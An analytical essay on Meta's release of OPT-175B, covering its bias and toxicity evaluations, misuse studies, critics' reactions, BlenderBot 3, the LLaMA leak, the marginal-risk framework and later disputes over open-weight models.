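In the launch paper, Zhang and colleagues called OPT-175B's safety and bias results "largely comparable" with GPT-3's, with some variation in toxicity and hate speech detection. They also wrote that OPT-175B had a "high propensity" to generate toxic language and reinforce stereotypes, even after relatively innocuous prompts. These statements can both be true, since GPT-3 had the same faults. But of the paper's tests, only the stereotype benchmarks clearly support "comparable". OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than GPT-3's Davinci model, and the paper had no GPT-3 results for dialogue safety.

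The team also wrote that it had extensively evaluated all the released models, but the bias and toxicity results cover only OPT-175B. HELM later tested the 66-billion-parameter version, which anyone could download. On BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts, its output was toxic 1.8 percent of the time, while the other 29 models tested were all below 1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues cited 13 works on reducing bias and toxicity but applied none of them, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. They left it to future users to add safeguards or, where necessary, avoid the model. One good reason for this choice is that researchers need an untreated model to study where toxic output comes from or test whether a remedy works. Also, some remedies only steer the output during generation, so anyone with the weights could leave them out.

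The replication argument is flawed, though. The team said OPT was more toxic and more stereotyped than GPT-3 because its training data was different. If that was right, filtering the Reddit comments would have brought OPT closer to GPT-3. The team could also have released a treated version alongside the raw one. Instead it relied on the licence, the screening of applicants and a warning that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". The test results support that warning, particularly for chatbots.

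### Misuse

The launch tests all examined what OPT might write or misjudge in ordinary use or when someone provoked it. The team did not test how useful the model would be to someone who wanted to do harm, for example by writing convincing disinformation, phishing messages or spam, or by impersonating someone. It also did not test whether users could extract private or copyrighted text from the model.

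Liang and colleagues filled some of these gaps six months later. They found that OPT-175B could reproduce long passages of the children's book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* They also had six models write headlines supporting a given claim and paid crowdworkers to rate them from 1 to 5. OPT's headlines averaged 3.8 for supporting the claim and 4.3 for looking like real news, compared with 3.6 and 4.1 for Davinci. The difference in how much the headlines looked like real news was statistically significant. OPT and the other models were worse at writing divisive social media posts for a particular audience.

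The raters were not experts on disinformation and may have been too generous. But the researchers had only prompted the models, and they advised treating the results as a lower bound because a determined propagandist could fine-tune a model. The Middlebury researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-2 this way in 2019, and the OPT team could have run the same experiment before it released the weights.

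## Since May 2022: whether releasing the model helped or harmed safety

### Reactions in May 2022

Most of the researchers whom journalists asked about OPT-175B welcomed it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who often criticises how companies develop language models, told *MIT Technology Review* that she applauded the transparency. The logbook and the paper also provided transparency, so we can't tell from her praise whether she thought sharing the weights was safe. In the same article, Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at Hugging Face, the company behind the BigScience project, called the release "a great move".

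Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, was more worried. According to Slator, a news site about the translation industry, she warned that OPT could produce harmful content both directly and through the applications researchers would build on it. Joelle Pineau acknowledged that the risk of harm was not zero, but said that withholding a model because it might be dangerous was "not a research mindset". She wanted many people to help decide what a model should and shouldn't write.

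Outside scrutiny may reveal flaws in OPT, but that doesn't really answer Mitchell, because people who use a chatbot built on it may never hear about those flaws. Pineau told IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) that she expected researchers to start by building other systems with the model, such as translators and chatbots, so Mitchell wasn't describing a remote possibility. The noncommercial licence was a better answer, because it at least kept OPT out of other companies' products.

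Other critics thought Meta had been too restrictive. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, called the logbook unprecedented and the release a good step, but said that a model available only on request and for noncommercial use "falls short of truly open". Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher at the University of California, Irvine, doubted that the restrictions were mainly about safety. UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* reproduces his suggestion that barring commercial use might be the only way for a company to justify building and releasing such a model at all. Pineau acknowledged that many groups inside Meta were interested in using OPT commercially. But the same licence can protect a business and keep an unsafe model out of products, so the restriction could still be useful even if Singh was right.

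Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had a more practical objection. He would have loved to use OPT-175B, he said in a remark quoted in *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but few labs had the equipment to run it. Each weight takes up two bytes in the usual format, so the model needs

$$175 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 350 \text{ GB}$$

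of memory before it does any work. The largest common data-centre graphics cards held 80 GB, so the weights alone filled more than four of them. A lab could rent a server with eight such cards for about $10 an hour in 2022 if it committed to several months. That comes to $240 a day, which many research grants could cover for a short experiment, or about $88,000 a year, which most could not. So Sap was right that few labs could run the model on their own machines, but more of them could have afforded to study it briefly.

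### The proposal for a review board

On 17 May, two weeks after the launch, Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that developers should not each set their own release policy. They said that one developer could harm everyone by releasing a powerful and unsafe model, and that developers who kept their lessons to themselves would leave others to rediscover the same harms. They accepted that existing models might not be dangerous enough to justify limits, but wanted a process for release decisions in place before more capable models arrived.

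They suggested a review board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, that would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models it will share and what research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the goals of the work, the kind of access it needs and how to manage its ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal.
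4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer makes the final decision.

The developer could overrule the board, but outsiders would know if it did. In her July account of Meta's own screening, Zhang mentioned no outside reviewers and no plan for managing risks.

A board would have struggled with the volume. Meta received more than 4,500 requests in twelve weeks. Assigning three reviewers to each would have required more than 13,500 reviews, or over 1,100 a week, for a single model. However, Liang and colleagues recommended starting small, and a board could have saved its full process for unusual requests.

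Their discussion of access was more useful for a case like OPT. They pointed out that a developer can keep the weights on computers it controls and let researchers use the model there. This would let researchers do much more than an API allows and solve Sap's hardware problem, and the developer could still cut off someone who misused the model. But Meta would have had to pay for hundreds of groups' experiments or charge the groups for them. Meta let approved applicants download the weights instead.

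Liang and colleagues also objected to equating democratisation with access. In their view, democracy requires fair procedures for deciding things together. Meta's announcement promised to democratise access to large language models, but Meta alone chose who received the largest one. Liang and colleagues thanked 23 people for feedback, including Zhang. This doesn't show that she endorsed the board, since they also thanked Jeff Dean of Google, which had published papers about its largest models but had not released the models.

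The next day, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, sided with Meta. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) described GPT-3 as open for applications but closed for research. He argued that nobody can keep a technology secret forever, so it is better to study it and then regulate it. He also doubted that open weights would make misinformation much cheaper, since OpenAI already charged as little as a penny for 10,000 words. That price was for the weakest version, but even the most expensive, at about 70 cents, cost far less than a human writer. In response to OpenAI's point about cutting off abusers, he said that monitoring customers turns into content moderation, which is notoriously difficult. This argument is weaker, because catching only some abusers is still better than being unable to catch any.

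### BlenderBot 3

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on the model, to adults in the United States. Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal, who shared first authorship of the OPT paper with Zhang, worked on the chatbot, but Zhang is not an author of its paper. The largest version is OPT-175B with further training on conversations, question answering and dialogue safety (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). It can search the web and store notes about earlier parts of a conversation.

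The researchers compared this version with the original OPT-175B before adding any safety filters. They gave OPT either instructions alone ("zero-shot") or instructions with worked examples ("few-shot"). The table shows the percentage of replies on Safety Bench that at least one of three automatic tools flagged as unsafe.

| Incoming message | OPT-175B, zero-shot | OPT-175B, few-shot | BlenderBot 3 (175B) |
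|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Real-world noise | 12.8 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Unsafe | 38.9 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Adversarial | 22.2 | 30.0 | 27.8 |

The extra training helped with the first three kinds of message but not clearly with adversarial ones, where someone was trying to provoke a bad reply. It also did not reduce how often the model treated terms for different groups differently in a test, which was 73 percent of pairs of terms before the training and 74 percent after. So the OPT team was right to recommend fine-tuning before anyone used the model for dialogue, but fine-tuning did not remove the problems.

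Within days, users found the remaining problems in BlenderBot 3. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reports that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter posted screenshots in which the chatbot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated a stereotype about rich Jews. Thorbecke (2022), in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, got similar claims about Trump and a statement that there was "definitely a lot of evidence" of a stolen election.

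Pineau called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building better systems. In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), she reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or nearly 300. Only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, so the real number was probably higher. It is also hard to say how much OPT contributed to these replies, because the chatbot drew on web searches and some users were deliberately provoking it.

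Three months earlier, the model card for OPT-175B had ruled out real-world deployment. The chatbot was far from a commercial product, since Meta required users to accept that it was for research and entertainment and might make false or offensive statements. Still, members of the public were now talking to a model built on OPT-175B, as Mitchell had expected, and Meta itself had released it.

Meta's researchers used conversations from the demonstration to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, which gave safer replies in difficult situations, according to ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They also released conversations that users had agreed to share. But Meta already had OPT's weights, so this is stronger evidence for releasing data and testing in public than for giving outsiders the weights.

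Unlike the OPT paper, the BlenderBot paper also gives a reason for screening applicants only for the largest model. Shuster and colleagues wrote that they expected the potential for misuse to grow with size, so they let anyone download the version with 30 billion parameters and required applications for the one with 175 billion. The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large a model must be before a developer should screen applicants.

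### Research that used OPT's weights

Outside researchers used the weights most visibly to reduce the hardware that large models need. In *GPTQ*, Frantar and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B by storing each weight in three or four bits instead of sixteen, with little loss of accuracy. At three bits, the weights take up about 66 GB and fit on a single 80 GB GPU. Nobody could have done this through an API. It isn't safety research, but it weakened Sap's objection because a lab could now run the model on much less equipment, as could anyone else who had the weights.

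Some work on the smaller models was closer to what the OPT team had hoped for. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal et al., 2022) studied how the 66-billion-parameter model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It found that removing about 70 percent of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another, had little effect on performance. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) used a small OPT model to test a way of hiding a statistical signal in generated text, so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. The method changes the model's word probabilities as it writes, which requires more control than an ordinary API gives.

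These two studies support the case for releasing weights, but both used models that anyone could download. The evidence for the restricted release of OPT-175B is weaker. Stanford's HELM project tested the full model for bias and toxicity, but it tested GPT-3 in the same ways through OpenAI's API, so such tests don't require the weights. In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. After that, the main advantage of OPT-175B was that it resembled GPT-3 more closely.

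### The LLaMA leak

Meta again used an application process for its next series of language models, LLaMA. On 24 February 2023 it offered the models, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, another DeepLearning.AI news item.

The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Such requests can remove a file from a website, but a developer can't recall weights, whatever the licence says, because people who have already downloaded them keep their copies and can upload them again.

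An application process also gets riskier as it admits more people. If each of n recipients has an independent probability p of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Meta AI reported that it had approved 668 entities for access to OPT-175B by late July 2022. If each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 49 percent. At one in two hundred, it would be more than 96 percent. The real probabilities are unknown, and many entities included several people, but screening would have to be extremely good to prevent a leak of a model shared this widely.

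Screening also can't control what approved users do. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA into a chatbot that people prompted to write hate speech. He said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

There is no comparable story about OPT-175B. Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that *Vice* had described the LLaMA leak as the first of a major technology company's proprietary model, which suggests that nobody had noticed an earlier one. The converted copy of OPT-175B on Hugging Face has no date or account of where its uploader got the weights. The licence allowed users to distribute copies, so it isn't clear that this one was a leak. There is also no well-documented case of someone using OPT-175B to cause harm, although Meta had no way to monitor what people did with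 it.

This doesn't show that the screening worked, because hardware may have protected OPT-175B better than the application form did. LLaMA was also much more tempting to share. It beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, and the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a laptop. OPT-175B was no better than GPT-3 and needed a server, and people who wanted an open model of that size could download BLOOM. The person who converted OPT-175B at home reported using about 600 GB of hard-disk space in place of memory.

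People drew opposite lessons from the LLaMA leak. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that once a model has leaked, only honest users follow its restrictions. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions were withholding their weights while they consulted Meta, even though people with worse intentions could do as they liked. The article concluded that openness brings more benefits overall.

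US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal thought Meta should have been more careful. In a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, they warned that open models "will always be available to bad actors" after release. They also asked how Meta had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Once a model has leaked, further restrictions on honest researchers are rather pointless, but the possibility of a leak is also a reason to assess a model before the first download as if everyone will eventually have it.

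### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This was a better comparison than the one used in much of the earlier argument, which measured open models against a world in which nobody could misuse a language model. Liang and Pineau also worked on the paper, and Pineau's employer had an obvious interest in the answer.

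The framework has six steps. An analyst identifies a specific threat, estimates the existing risk without open models, and assesses how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. The evidence was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models for several threats, but they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

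The marginal risk of disinformation from OPT-175B was probably small. In May 2022, propagandists could already pay OpenAI a few cents for GPT-3's text, at the risk of losing their accounts, or download GPT-NeoX-20B. Social networks could look for coordinated fake accounts whichever model had written the posts. OPT-175B added a larger model that nobody could switch off, but only for people who could pay for the hardware and had either passed Meta's screening or got a copy from someone who had. It added even less after BLOOM came out. Still, HELM's finding that OPT wrote convincing headlines is a reason not to put the marginal risk at zero.

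If BLOOM made OPT-175B less useful to propagandists, it also made the model less useful to safety researchers. Supporters of the release who count only the harm that OPT-175B added should also count only the benefit it added, not everything researchers learned from open models.

Judging releases one at a time could also miss a large risk that builds up over a long series of them. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every step can look small. This matters little for OPT-175B by itself, but Meta also hoped to change how the field shares its models.

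### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Meta went on to release more capable models more freely, starting in July 2023 with Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. Zuckerberg later became more cautious, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

By late 2026, Chinese companies were releasing the strongest open-weight models, and at least one had tried to make a model safer before letting people download it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The OPT team had applied no mitigations. Moonshot's approach is harder to undo than a filter, because a user has to train the missing knowledge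 back in. But the effect was modest, and the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

American politicians were by then also worried about who makes the open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The chairs wanted to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They recommended that the United States build up its own open models, not that developers keep weights closed.
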